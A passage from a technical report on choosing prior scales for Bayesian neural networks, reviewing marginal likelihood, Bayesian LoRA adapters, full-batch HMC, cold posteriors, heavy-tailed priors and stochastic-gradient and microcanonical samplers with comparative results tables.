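Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on noisy data generated from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. A model with only three frequencies fitted visibly worse, but its log marginal likelihood on 100 observations was 53.8, against 28.9 for the correct model. The correct model predicted better after about 50 observations, but its marginal likelihood did not exceed the simpler model's until 297.

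Fitted scales can go wrong in a similar way. If the weights that generalise best are large but smaller weights fit moderately well, the marginal likelihood may be highest at a scale too small for the best weights. Lotfi and colleagues expect this bias towards underfitting to disappear as data accumulate. Overfitting is also possible if the prior has enough adjustable parameters to be tuned to the training set.

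In neural networks, the Laplace approximation adds its own errors because its Gaussian covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. The number of symmetric copies of a peak does not depend on σ, so omitting them should not by itself distort the choice of scale, though it can distort comparisons between networks of different widths.

Lotfi and colleagues trained 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following Immer's set-up. With every prior precision fixed at 100, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy. The correlation was negative at 0.1 and more negative at 0.001, although the precision had little effect on test accuracy.

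The best reply is that, in the same experiment, the correlation became positive again when Lotfi and colleagues fitted the precision instead of fixing it. With one precision for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks, but the overall positive correlation was stronger with one per layer, much as MacKay had found on the robot arm. They accept that fitting the scales repairs the correlation here, but object that there is no general recipe for how many scales to fit. MacKay advised looking for better models when the correlation is poor, but Lotfi and colleagues warn that a wider search can itself overfit.

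Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms and scores only the later observations, given the earlier ones. It correlated positively with accuracy at all the precisions they tried, except for some very large, overconfident convolutional networks. But holding back part of the data for scoring loses some of the advantage that MacKay's method has over a validation set.

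For this report's narrower question of how to set a given network's scales, the objection matters most when the data set is small, which is also when a fitted scale omits the most uncertainty.

### Adapters for language models

Large language models have far too many weights for even a Kronecker-factored treatment to be convenient, but fine-tuning often changes only a few of them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training learns a correction:

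$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to the roughly 6 million adapter weights of LLaMA2-7B. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves an ordinary fine-tuned adapter unchanged. It computes Kronecker-factored curvature, storing the large factors in compressed form. It then treats the network's outputs as linear in the adapter weights near the solution, which gives the outputs a Gaussian distribution, and averages the answer probabilities over draws from that distribution.

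Yang and colleagues set the prior scale in two ways. They either maximise the Laplace marginal likelihood on the training data, or hold out 20% of that data and choose the scale that best predicts the held-out part. With the held-out data, they can also compare against temperature scaling, which divides all the model's output scores by one fitted number to make it less confident. The table gives log predictive densities on four question-answering tasks. Its last two columns come from separate runs on less training data, stopped at different points.

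| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Laplace, scale from marginal likelihood | Temperature scaling | Laplace, scale from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | −3.15 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | −3.28 | −0.88 | −0.90 | −0.86 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.99 | −0.65 | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| BoolQ | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.34 |

Questions in WinoGrande, the first task, have two possible answers, so giving each a probability of 50% scores −0.69. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than that because it was often confidently wrong. Its accuracy was 67%, and a model that accurate would score −0.63 if it always gave its answer a probability of 67%. Laplace-LoRA had the same accuracy and scored −0.60, which is only slightly better. Most of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning therefore comes from lowering the model's confidence overall, which is why temperature scaling came within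 0.05 of Laplace-LoRA on all six tasks that Yang and colleagues tested.

Fine-tuning with ten rounds of curvature estimation took at most about 14% longer than fine-tuning alone and used 1–5% more memory. A single round would be enough in practice.

### Newer adapters and their priors

Later methods mostly replace the Laplace approximation with noise on the adapter weights, and they set the scales differently. BLoB (2024) uses variational inference to learn a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$, under a standard Gaussian prior whose scale is fixed at 1. ScalaBL (2025) uses the same approach but puts the distribution on only $r$ numbers per adapter, where $r$ is the rank. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) (TFB) adds noise to an adapter that is already trained. It searches for the largest noise scale that keeps performance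 on a reference data set within a set tolerance, so this scale describes the approximate posterior rather than the prior.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives both $A$ and $B$ a prior based on sparse Gaussian processes and uses a more flexible posterior than a plain Gaussian. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise on each entry of $A$ proportional to the entry's size, with a proportionality factor that depends on the input. It takes its weakly informative prior from earlier work on adaptive dropout. Its mean prediction is the same as an ordinary adapter's and takes no extra computation.

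*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared the Laplace method, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL on Qwen3 models. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. On WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary adapters when training data were scarce, but the differences shrank as the training set grew.

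Laplace-LoRA's results were inconsistent across data sets, and its memory use at prediction time grew steeply with model size. The 1–5% that Yang and colleagues measured covers only fine-tuning and curvature estimation. Prediction also needs the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the adapter weights for each new input, which probably accounts for the difference. The other Bayesian methods used about as much memory as an ordinary adapter, but needed ten forward passes per prediction.

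The clearest benefit appeared when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. The task was to match a plotted curve to its formula, with ten labelled examples at the start and ten more added each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had better log predictive densities than the ordinary adapter, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace did poorly because its curvature estimate was based on so few examples. The same estimate determines γ, so a prior scale fitted by marginal likelihood would also be unreliable with so little data.

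## Sampling an image network on the whole data set, with the scale held fixed

The methods of the previous section approximate the posterior around one trained solution, so we can't use them to learn what the exact posterior of a large network would predict. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came closer to the exact predictions by running HMC on a modern image network. They computed every gradient on the whole training set, which took 512 of Google's TPU chips. They fixed the prior scale in advance, which removes the funnel and leaves only the computation needed to sample the weights.

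### Seventy thousand steps per draw

The main network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with about 270,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues made two changes so that the likelihood was a proper function of the weights. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that normalises each image separately.

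Every weight had an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/5, so σ = 0.447. They set the duration of each trajectory to πσ/2, for the reason given under Neal's funnel. Their step size was $10^{-5}$, so one draw took

$$\frac{\pi \times 0.447}{2 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 70{,}248 \text{ leapfrog steps.}$$

As in Neal's thin ellipse, the widest directions determine how far a trajectory has to travel, and the narrowest keep the step tiny.

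The experiment used three chains, each with 50 burn-in iterations and 240 retained draws. By the cost formula in the first section, that is 70,248 gradients per draw × 290 draws × 3 chains, or about 61 million passes over the training set. Neal's CIFAR-10 run made 100,000 passes, and ordinary training makes a few hundred. The number of gradients per draw is by far the largest factor. A single chain that kept only one draw after burn-in would still need 3.6 million passes, so using fewer chains or draws could not bring the computation close to that of ordinary training.

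At a fixed step size, the number of steps per draw is proportional to the prior scale σ. A prior variance of 1 would raise it to about 157,000, and a variance of 1/40 would lower it to about 25,000.

### Did the chains converge?

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for both the weights and the predicted probabilities on test images. It was close to 1 for most weights and most predictions, but very large for some weights, so the chains did not mix in every direction. Some of this poor mixing may be harmless because of the symmetries discussed earlier.

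They also found that one long chain represented the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. That is encouraging for anyone running a single chain, but three chains can't rule out an important region that none of them reached. Different HMC chains predicted the same class for 94% of the test images, and they would presumably agree on some of the rest after longer runs.

### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

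The table compares HMC with ordinary training, an ensemble of separately trained networks, variational inference, and SGLD, a sampler that uses small batches of data and omits the acceptance test. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and similar damage. Agreement is the share of clean test images on which a method chose the same class as HMC.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
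|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |

On clean images, HMC was six percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. The baseline is low because it used no data augmentation. A similar network trained with randomly flipped and shifted images reaches about 92%, higher than HMC's accuracy here.

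On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single trained network, and all the approximations that need less compute beat it by at least four points. This result is more troubling, since reliable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is one of the main reasons for using a Bayesian network.

One of the study's authors later explained the problem and some remedies in a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. It comes from weights that the training data don't constrain. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph are usually similar, so certain combinations of them, such as a chequerboard of alternating signs, are always near zero. Filter weights in that direction hardly affect the training loss, so weight decay pulls them to zero, whereas the posterior leaves them at their prior spread of 0.447. Suppose the chequerboard combination has a size of 0.02 in clean images and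 0.5 in noisy ones. A typical posterior network then responds to it with 0.009 on clean images and 0.22 on noisy ones, while the trained network's response stays near zero.

Learning one σ for the layer would do little about this, because the same σ also has to suit the filter weights that matter. The prior would need a smaller scale specifically in the directions that the training images don't cover.

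### Prior variance and normalisation

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the sampling with different prior variances. Very narrow priors hurt the predictions, but the wider ones all gave similar results. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a mixture of Gaussians or a heavier-tailed logistic distribution also made little difference.

Part of this robustness probably comes from the architecture. Normalisation divides each filter's response by its typical size, so multiplying all of a filter's weights by 10 leaves the output practically unchanged. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero gives every direction the same probability whatever the value of σ. In normalised layers, σ therefore has almost no effect on which functions the prior favours.

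Learning a scale for such a layer would therefore be pointless, because the likelihood would hardly depend on it and its posterior would be nearly the same as the hyperprior. The scale still matters for the parts of the network that are not normalised, such as the output layer, where it limits how confident the predictions can be. In networks without any normalisation, such as Neal's and Yao's, it matters in every layer.

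### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, a much less favourable result had cast suspicion on the Gaussian prior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews from the IMDB website. The posterior average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. It improved when they raised the posterior density to a power:

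$$p_T(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \big[\, p(D \mid w)\, p(w) \,\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1.$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 for the true posterior, and a value below 1 gives a "cold" posterior. With a Gaussian prior, cooling is the same as counting every observation $1/T$ times and multiplying the prior variance by $T$. At $T = 0.01$, this is equivalent to having 100 copies of the data and a prior ten times narrower. Together, these changes keep the posterior's peak in place and shrink its width by a factor of about ten, whereas changing σ alone would move the peak.

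For the image network, predictions improved consistently at temperatures below 1/10 and were still better at $T = 10^{-4}$ than at $T = 1$. The text classifier predicted best at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.2. This is a problem for Bayesian inference, because temperatures below 1 overcount the data, which should make predictions worse if the model and the sampler are both right.

Wenzel and colleagues first looked for a fault in the sampler, which used gradients from small batches and no acceptance test. Its draws passed two checks taken from physics. On small networks with data generated from the model, it agreed closely with HMC, and the best temperature was 1. Batches of 32 to 256 images all gave the same pattern. So they turned to the prior, a standard Gaussian on every weight. Networks drawn from it assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which few people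 would expect of a classifier before seeing the data.

They tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10 on the image network, and a cold posterior was best at every one, so they concluded that rescaling the Gaussian prior would not fix the problem. At 0.001, the predictions were poor at all temperatures. The advantage of a cold posterior also grew as they made fully connected networks deeper or wider, which is consistent with the prior's influence growing with network size.

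Wenzel's ResNet-20 was also normalised, so by the normalisation argument, changing the variance of most of its weights could hardly have changed the prior over functions. This makes the sweep weaker evidence about scales in general.

### Data augmentation and clean labels

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the benefit of cooling largely to data augmentation. Wenzel's image network was trained on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, but the HMC network was not. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel's sampler with and without augmentation, cooling improved the predictions only with augmentation.

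Augmentation interferes with the likelihood because the program runs the network on many versions of each image but counts them as one observation. If the altered copies carry some of the information that new images would, the likelihood undercounts the evidence, and a temperature below 1 partly compensates. One earlier group had counted each image five times for this reason, which amounts to $T = 1/5$. Wenzel and colleagues had found that the cold posterior effect remained when they removed practices such as augmentation from a modified ResNet, but they called that experiment slightly inconclusive.

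The text classifier doesn't fit this explanation, since its training involved no augmentation. Using the same reviews and the same type of network, Izmailov and colleagues found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log predictive density. Colder posteriors only slightly improved calibration (how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies).

The two studies used different samplers and different priors. Wenzel's prior variance was 1, while Izmailov's was 1/40 according to the main text and 1/50 according to the appendix. Nobody varied the sampler and the prior scale separately in this comparison, so a badly chosen scale may explain part of Wenzel's result. Wenzel and colleagues found that the text classifier's posterior predictions quickly got worse on smaller training sets, where the prior has more influence, and they took this as a sign of a problematic prior.

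In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) attribute the problem to the usual priors, which put too much probability on networks that treat the labels as noisy. People chose and checked the images in MNIST and CIFAR carefully, so labelling one of them again would almost always give the same answer. Suppose an image enters the data set only if three people independently give it the same label. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three agree on it is 0.8³ = 0.51, so the correct likelihood counts the image three times, while the ordinary likelihood counts it once.

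In regression with a Gaussian process, Adlam and colleagues show that every temperature corresponds to the exact posterior under some modified prior, and that tuning $T$ is like fitting the prior to the data. Raising the Gaussian prior and the Gaussian likelihood to the power $1/T$ multiplies the prior covariance and the noise variance by $T$, which leaves the mean prediction unchanged and multiplies its variance by $T$. The shared variance σ² in the Student-t process from the section on Neal plays the same role. With the same hyperprior and 50 observations, if the targets were half as large as σ² = 1 implies, the expected σ² would be 0.32. Learning this scale would therefore set the temperature without validation data.

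Adlam and colleagues point out that classification has no such equivalence, because the likelihood contains no noise variance that could shrink along with the prior. Learning a classifier's scales can correct a prior that is too wide or too narrow, but it can't make up for a likelihood that undercounts augmented or carefully checked data.

### Heavier tails

A Gaussian may also have the wrong shape, whatever its scale. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2021) looked for better shapes by examining networks trained without weight decay, so that no prior influenced the weights. In a fully connected network on MNIST with 100 units per hidden layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were closer to a Laplace distribution. A ResNet-20 had heavy-tailed weights in its early layers and nearly Gaussian weights in later ones. In convolutional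 networks, the weights for neighbouring pixels were strongly correlated.

They then used these shapes as priors and sampled with small batches, running each chain for 2,700 passes over the data. In fully connected networks, Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower test error and better log predictive density than the Gaussian in nearly every case, and the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed. Results for calibration and for recognising unfamiliar images were mixed. In ResNets, a Gaussian prior with correlations between neighbouring pixels improved classification but slightly strengthened the cold posterior effect.

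So the prior seems to be at fault in fully connected networks. The question remains open for ResNets, where Fortuin and colleagues consider the results compatible with either a misspecified likelihood or data augmentation.

A Student-t prior amounts to a separate learned scale for every weight, as the first section showed. Learning one scale per layer doesn't have the same effect, because all the weights in the layer are Gaussian given the shared σ, so their histogram looks Gaussian too. In a layer with 10,000 weights, a Gaussian prior would put fewer than one weight on average more than four standard deviations from zero, whatever the value of σ, while a Laplace prior would put about 35 there. Anyone convinced by the heavy-tailed results would therefore want scales for individual weights or units, as in the horseshoe networks, and would expect little from layer scales alone.

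### Setting the scales by formula

Instead of being learned, the scale for each layer can be fixed in advance with the rules practitioners already use to set the size of the initial random weights. The He rule, for ReLU units, sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. The Glorot rule is similar, but for tanh and sigmoid units. Both keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer, whereas with σ = 1 and 100 ReLU units per layer, the typical signal grows about sevenfold at every layer.

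Jawla and Kelleher (2025), in *Layer wise Scaled Gaussian Priors for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used such rules to set fixed prior variances and measured the effect on NUTS. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 12 ReLU units on eight small tabular data sets, such as bank records and medical histories. Compared with a variance of 1 throughout, the layer-wise prior cut sampling time by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4.

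They also varied a single variance for the whole network. These results are for the Stroke data, where the task is to predict which patients will have a stroke. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class.

| Prior variance | Balanced accuracy | Sampling time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 107 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 421 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 426 |
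| Set by layer | 0.71 | 60 |

Widening the prior beyond a variance of 1 barely changed accuracy but increased the sampling time fourfold. The same pattern appeared in Izmailov's study, which used a network a thousand times larger.

Jawla and Kelleher's results do not consistently support their conclusion that layer-wise scaling should be the default and does not reduce classification performance. In the main comparison, the layer-wise prior had lower balanced accuracy than a variance of 1 on four of the eight data sets. The difference was only 0.01 on Banknote, but it was larger on Iris (classifying flower species), at 0.65 against 0.86, on Stroke, at 0.58 against 0.73, and on Yeast, at 0.34 against 0.45. Longer runs narrowed the gap on Iris and Yeast but did not close it. In the separate experiment on prior variances, the two priors were about equal on Iris and Stroke.

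Iris and Yeast also showed a clear cold posterior effect under the layer-wise prior. Cooling to $T = 0.1$ raised balanced accuracy from 0.44 to 0.87 on Iris and from 0.14 to 0.39 on Yeast. Jawla and Kelleher suspect that unbalanced classes cause the effect. Weighting the classes equally in the likelihood achieved much of the same improvement, raising the scores to 0.67 and 0.33.

Another likely cause is that the prior was too narrow for so little data to overcome, since Iris had only 30 training examples and Yeast had 149 for ten classes. Cooling would help by counting the data ten times. A learned scale could help more directly by widening the prior where the data support it, and centring its hyperprior on the formula's value would keep the formula's benefits as a starting point. Jawla and Kelleher do not include such a model in their comparisons.

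### The case for one Gaussian

*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) recommends the prior that the other studies blame, an isotropic Gaussian, which gives every weight the same variance. Its argument concerns networks with more units than the task needs.

Near a well-fitting set of weights, moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the network's outputs on the training data. The likelihood is flat in these directions and only the prior restricts the weights, so the posterior has exactly the prior's width. As a network grows, the flat directions come to outnumber the rest, and the distribution of a typical weight gets closer to its prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this prior conformity. They confirmed it with large-scale sampling, in one case taking 10 million draws from 10,000 chains.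 Weights in the middle layers closely matched their prior, while those in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much more concentrated.

The weights still depend on the data. In the larger networks too, the draws kept complex correlations, which variational methods tend to lose. Kobialka and colleagues also found that the log predictive density levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. They take the smooth, connected posterior of large networks as a sign that sampling is practical.

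An exact result shows how the prior divides the weights' size between layers. Consider a ReLU network without offsets, in which layer $l$ has $d_l$ weights with prior variance $\sigma_l^2$. For any posterior that vanishes at infinity, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle W_l, \nabla_{W_l} \mathcal{L} \rangle\big] + \frac{\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|^2}{\sigma_l^2} = d_l,$$

where $W_l$ holds the layer's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and the angle brackets denote the sum of elementwise products. Multiplying one layer by $c$ and another by $1/c$ doesn't change the output, which makes the first term the same for every layer. Subtracting the equations for two neighbouring layers gives

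$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\|W_l\|^2}{\sigma_l^2} - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|W_{l+1}\|^2}{\sigma_{l+1}^2} = d_l - d_{l+1}.$$

If two layers have the same number of weights and the same prior variance, their expected sums of squares are equal, whatever the data.

The same symmetry has a consequence for learned scales. In the non-centred form, layer $l$ has weights $\sigma_l z_l$, and a ReLU network without offsets computes

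$$f(x; \sigma_1 z_1, \dots, \sigma_L z_L) = (\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_L)\, f(x; z_1, \dots, z_L).$$

The likelihood therefore depends on the scales only through their product. In a two-layer network, scales of 0.1 and 10 define the same prior over functions as scales of 1 and 1, so we could not tell them apart from any amount of data. Equal scales are also easier to sample in the centred form, since a single step size then suits both layers. A fair argument for the isotropic Gaussian is that, for this kind of network, learning a separate scale for each layer adds unknowns without adding flexibility.

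The overall scale still matters, because doubling σ in a five-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by 32. That is a good reason to learn one scale for the whole network, or to learn the output layer's scale. The argument for equal scales is weaker when the network has offsets with their own priors, or tanh units, which saturate. MacKay's robot-arm network had both, and separate scales clearly improved its marginal likelihood.

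### Adding a learned scale to the large network

One run with a learned scale would replace a sweep over five prior variances. At the original trajectory length, with three chains of 290 iterations per variance, that sweep would take about 300 million passes over the data.

In the centred form, though, such a run would explore σ very slowly. The largest layers of a ResNet-20 have 36,864 weights each. If the data constrained them weakly, the energy limit would let their σ change by about 0.4% per trajectory, and doubling σ would take about 35,000 trajectories. At 70,248 steps each, that is 2.5 billion passes, 40 times the whole study's total. A run of 290 iterations would leave σ within a few per cent of its starting value, so the result would be hard to distinguish from one with a fixed scale.

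The non-centred form avoids this limit, and in a normalised layer it almost completely removes the dependence between the scale and the weights, but the scale of such a layer has almost no effect on the predictions. In a network like this one, the scales worth learning belong to the few parts that are not normalised, such as the output layer, which has only 650 weights and offsets. If the data constrained these weakly, their σ could move up or down by about 3% per trajectory even in the centred form. Doubling it would then take roughly 600 trajectories, about twice the length of one of Izmailov's chains.

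## Many short chains started from trained networks

Izmailov's run took 61 million passes over the data because every gradient used the whole training set and every draw took 70,000 steps. Other samplers need fewer passes because they compute gradients on small batches, or start each chain at a trained network and stop it after some tens of thousands of steps. Most also omit the accept-or-reject test. Each shortcut changes the distribution that the chain samples.

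### Gradients from small batches

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, resembles ordinary training with added noise. One step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\tilde{U}(w) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\tilde U$ is the potential energy estimated from a batch of $n$ of the $N$ training examples. The estimate multiplies the batch's share of the log likelihood by $N/n$ and leaves the log prior as it is.

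The noise in a batch gradient adds to the injected noise $\xi$. If the gradient estimate for one weight has variance $V$, each step of size $\varepsilon$ gains an extra variance of $\varepsilon^2 V/4$ on top of the intended $\varepsilon$, a ratio of $\varepsilon V/4$. Suppose the gradient for a single example has a standard deviation of 0.01, with 50,000 examples and batches of 500. Then $V = 500$. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the extra noise is about 1% of the intended amount, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 125%, which is like sampling at a temperature of 2.25. The ratio vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) gives this as the reason for reducing the step size during the run, although smaller steps also slow the chain.

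Gradient noise does more damage when the sampler uses momentum. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, proved that if HMC uses minibatch gradients, the posterior is no longer stationary and the distribution keeps spreading out. In Neal's picture of the puck, the noise is a random wind that keeps adding energy. An acceptance test would correct this, but it needs the whole data set, and it would reject most proposals after a long noisy trajectory.

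Their remedy was friction. The momentum update becomes

$$p \leftarrow p - \varepsilon\nabla\tilde U(w) - \varepsilon C p + \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, 2(C - \hat B)\varepsilon\big),$$

where $C$ is the friction and $\hat B$ is an estimate of the noise that the batches already supply, which is $\varepsilon V/2$ in theory. Friction removes energy at the rate at which the two sources of noise add it, so the posterior is stationary again in the limit of small steps. This method is known as SGHMC. Wenzel's sampler, described in the previous section, belongs to the same family.

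Chen and colleagues also learned the prior scales. They put gamma hyperpriors on their network's four weight-decay precisions and resampled these with a Gibbs step after every 100 sampler steps. Neal alternated in the same way, but with exact HMC instead of batch gradients.

Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, measured how using batches instead of the full data affects running time and accuracy. They moved a population of networks towards the posterior with short HMC trajectories. For a convolutional network with 96,658 weights on Fashion-MNIST, batches of 500 images took 444 seconds and reached 88.1% accuracy, while the full data took 10,865 seconds and reached 89.6%. Using batches for the first 90% of the iterations and the full data for the rest also reached 89.6%, in 1,532 seconds, about a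 seventh of the full-data time.

### Motion at a fixed energy

Microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo changes the dynamics instead of the gradients. The chain has a position $w$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, and it always moves at the same speed:

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\Big(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\Big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of unknowns and $dW$ is random noise. The gradient turns the direction towards more probable weights, and the factor $I - uu^\top$ removes any change in the length of $u$.

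Dividing by $d-1$ makes the posterior stationary. As a chain moves in direction $u$, the log posterior at its position rises at the rate $u \cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log posterior. Nearby chains must crowd together at the same rate to keep the posterior stationary. Turning every direction towards $g$ squeezes the directions together. On a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the rate of squeezing would be $(d-1)\,u \cdot g$ without the division, so dividing by $d-1$ leaves $u \cdot g$.

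Unlike HMC, microcanonical motion does not require resampling the momentum. It stays at one energy, and the posterior is stationary for any amount of noise η, including none. The noise still affects exploration, because it determines how far the chain travels before it loses its original direction.

Simulating the motion in finite steps introduces an error. Exact motion would conserve energy, so the change in energy indicates the size of the error. An acceptance test would remove the error, but it would force smaller steps in larger networks, as it does for HMC. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) omit the test and tune the step size until the variance of the energy error per weight falls to a chosen level, accepting the bias that remains.

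### Sixty thousand steps from each network

Their method, called MILE, has three stages:

1. **Train.** Train several networks separately from different random starting weights, stopping each when its validation score stops improving.
2. **Tune.** Start one chain at each trained network. Over 40,000 steps, adapt the step size, beginning with the optimiser's learning rate and lowering the permitted energy error gradually. Use 10,000 more steps to set the distance over which the chain forgets its direction.
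3. **Sample.** Take 10,000 steps and keep every tenth state.

Each step takes two gradients, so a chain always uses 120,000 gradient evaluations, each over the whole training set. With the original tuning settings, between 78% and 86% of chains on four small data sets ended in numerical failure, and with the new settings none did.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same method, describes a typical small regression problem. The network has three hidden layers of 16 units and about 700 weights. Each of ten chains runs for 60,000 steps and keeps 1,000 draws. In total, the chains produce 10,000 networks and use 1.2 million gradients.

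The comparison with NUTS used 12 chains and slightly smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives the log predictive density on test data, averaged over three splits, and the time in minutes. Sampling time is in addition to training time.

| Data set | Score, trained networks | Score, NUTS | Score, MILE | Training | NUTS sampling | MILE sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
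| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Sampling with either MILE or NUTS clearly beat averaging the trained networks. MILE's lead over NUTS is convincing only on the energy data, since elsewhere it is small compared with the variation between splits. MILE was eight or nine times as fast as NUTS on the two larger data sets, but no faster on the yacht data.

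MILE is faster mostly because it computes fewer gradients. NUTS ran close to its limit of 1,024 gradients in nearly every one of its 1,100 iterations, or about 1.1 million gradients per chain, nine times MILE's 120,000. Sommer and colleagues say that 1,000 NUTS draws on such networks are typically worth about 100 independent ones. If that ratio holds for both samplers here, an effective draw takes about 11,000 gradients with NUTS and 1,200 with MILE.

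MILE also handles larger networks. On Fashion-MNIST, with a network of 61,706 weights, one chain scored −0.225, about the same as an ensemble of ten trained networks (−0.227). Ten chains scored only slightly higher, at −0.216, while a single trained network averaged −0.361.

### The minibatch version

Computing 120,000 gradients on a full data set is feasible for a few thousand examples but not for a large image collection. In 2026, Sommer and colleagues replaced the full gradient with a batch gradient and dropped the injected noise, because the batch gradients supply enough noise themselves. In theory, this leaves the posterior stationary if the batch noise has the same size in every direction, but the size of real batch noise varies with direction, which introduces a bias.

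Their correction rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise, which makes the noise more uniform. On the three-layer regression networks, the log predictive density for the airfoil data was 0.67 with full gradients. With the same number of steps on batches of 256, the rescaled version scored 0.44 and SGHMC scored −0.18. With as many passes over the data as the full-gradient version, the rescaled version scored 0.63 and SGHMC scored 0.18.

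On larger networks the method also needed a rule that returns the chain to its previous position if the energy changes by more than it does in 98% of steps. Without this rule, a residual network with 11.2 million weights (ResNet-18) fell to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes.

The next table compares the full method with competing methods on that network and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, which classified photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class data set. Every method averaged eight chains or networks on the first model and four on the transformer. Cyclical SGLD is a version of SGLD whose step size repeatedly grows and shrinks.

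| Method | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, log predictive density | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 89.95% | −0.303 | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40% | −0.258 | 76.38% | −0.782 |
| SGHMC | 91.04% | −0.291 | 75.78% | −0.784 |
| Microcanonical | 91.35% | −0.260 | 77.32% | −0.771 |

Every sampler had a better log predictive density than the trained networks. The microcanonical sampler tied with cyclical SGLD on the residual network and was narrowly the best on the transformer. Its lead on the transformer depends on the initial step size. Its log predictive density there was −0.771 at the best value, 0.15, but fell to −0.893 at 0.10 and to −1.059 at 0.20, which is worse than the trained networks.

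Sommer and colleagues call their method robust, and it was robust to the choice of step size on a small language model with 10.8 million weights. It improved on the trained networks at nearly every step size over a thousandfold range, while SGHMC failed badly at the largest. But at its best step size, SGHMC had the lowest perplexity (4.26, against 4.30).

### Does sampling cost as much as training?

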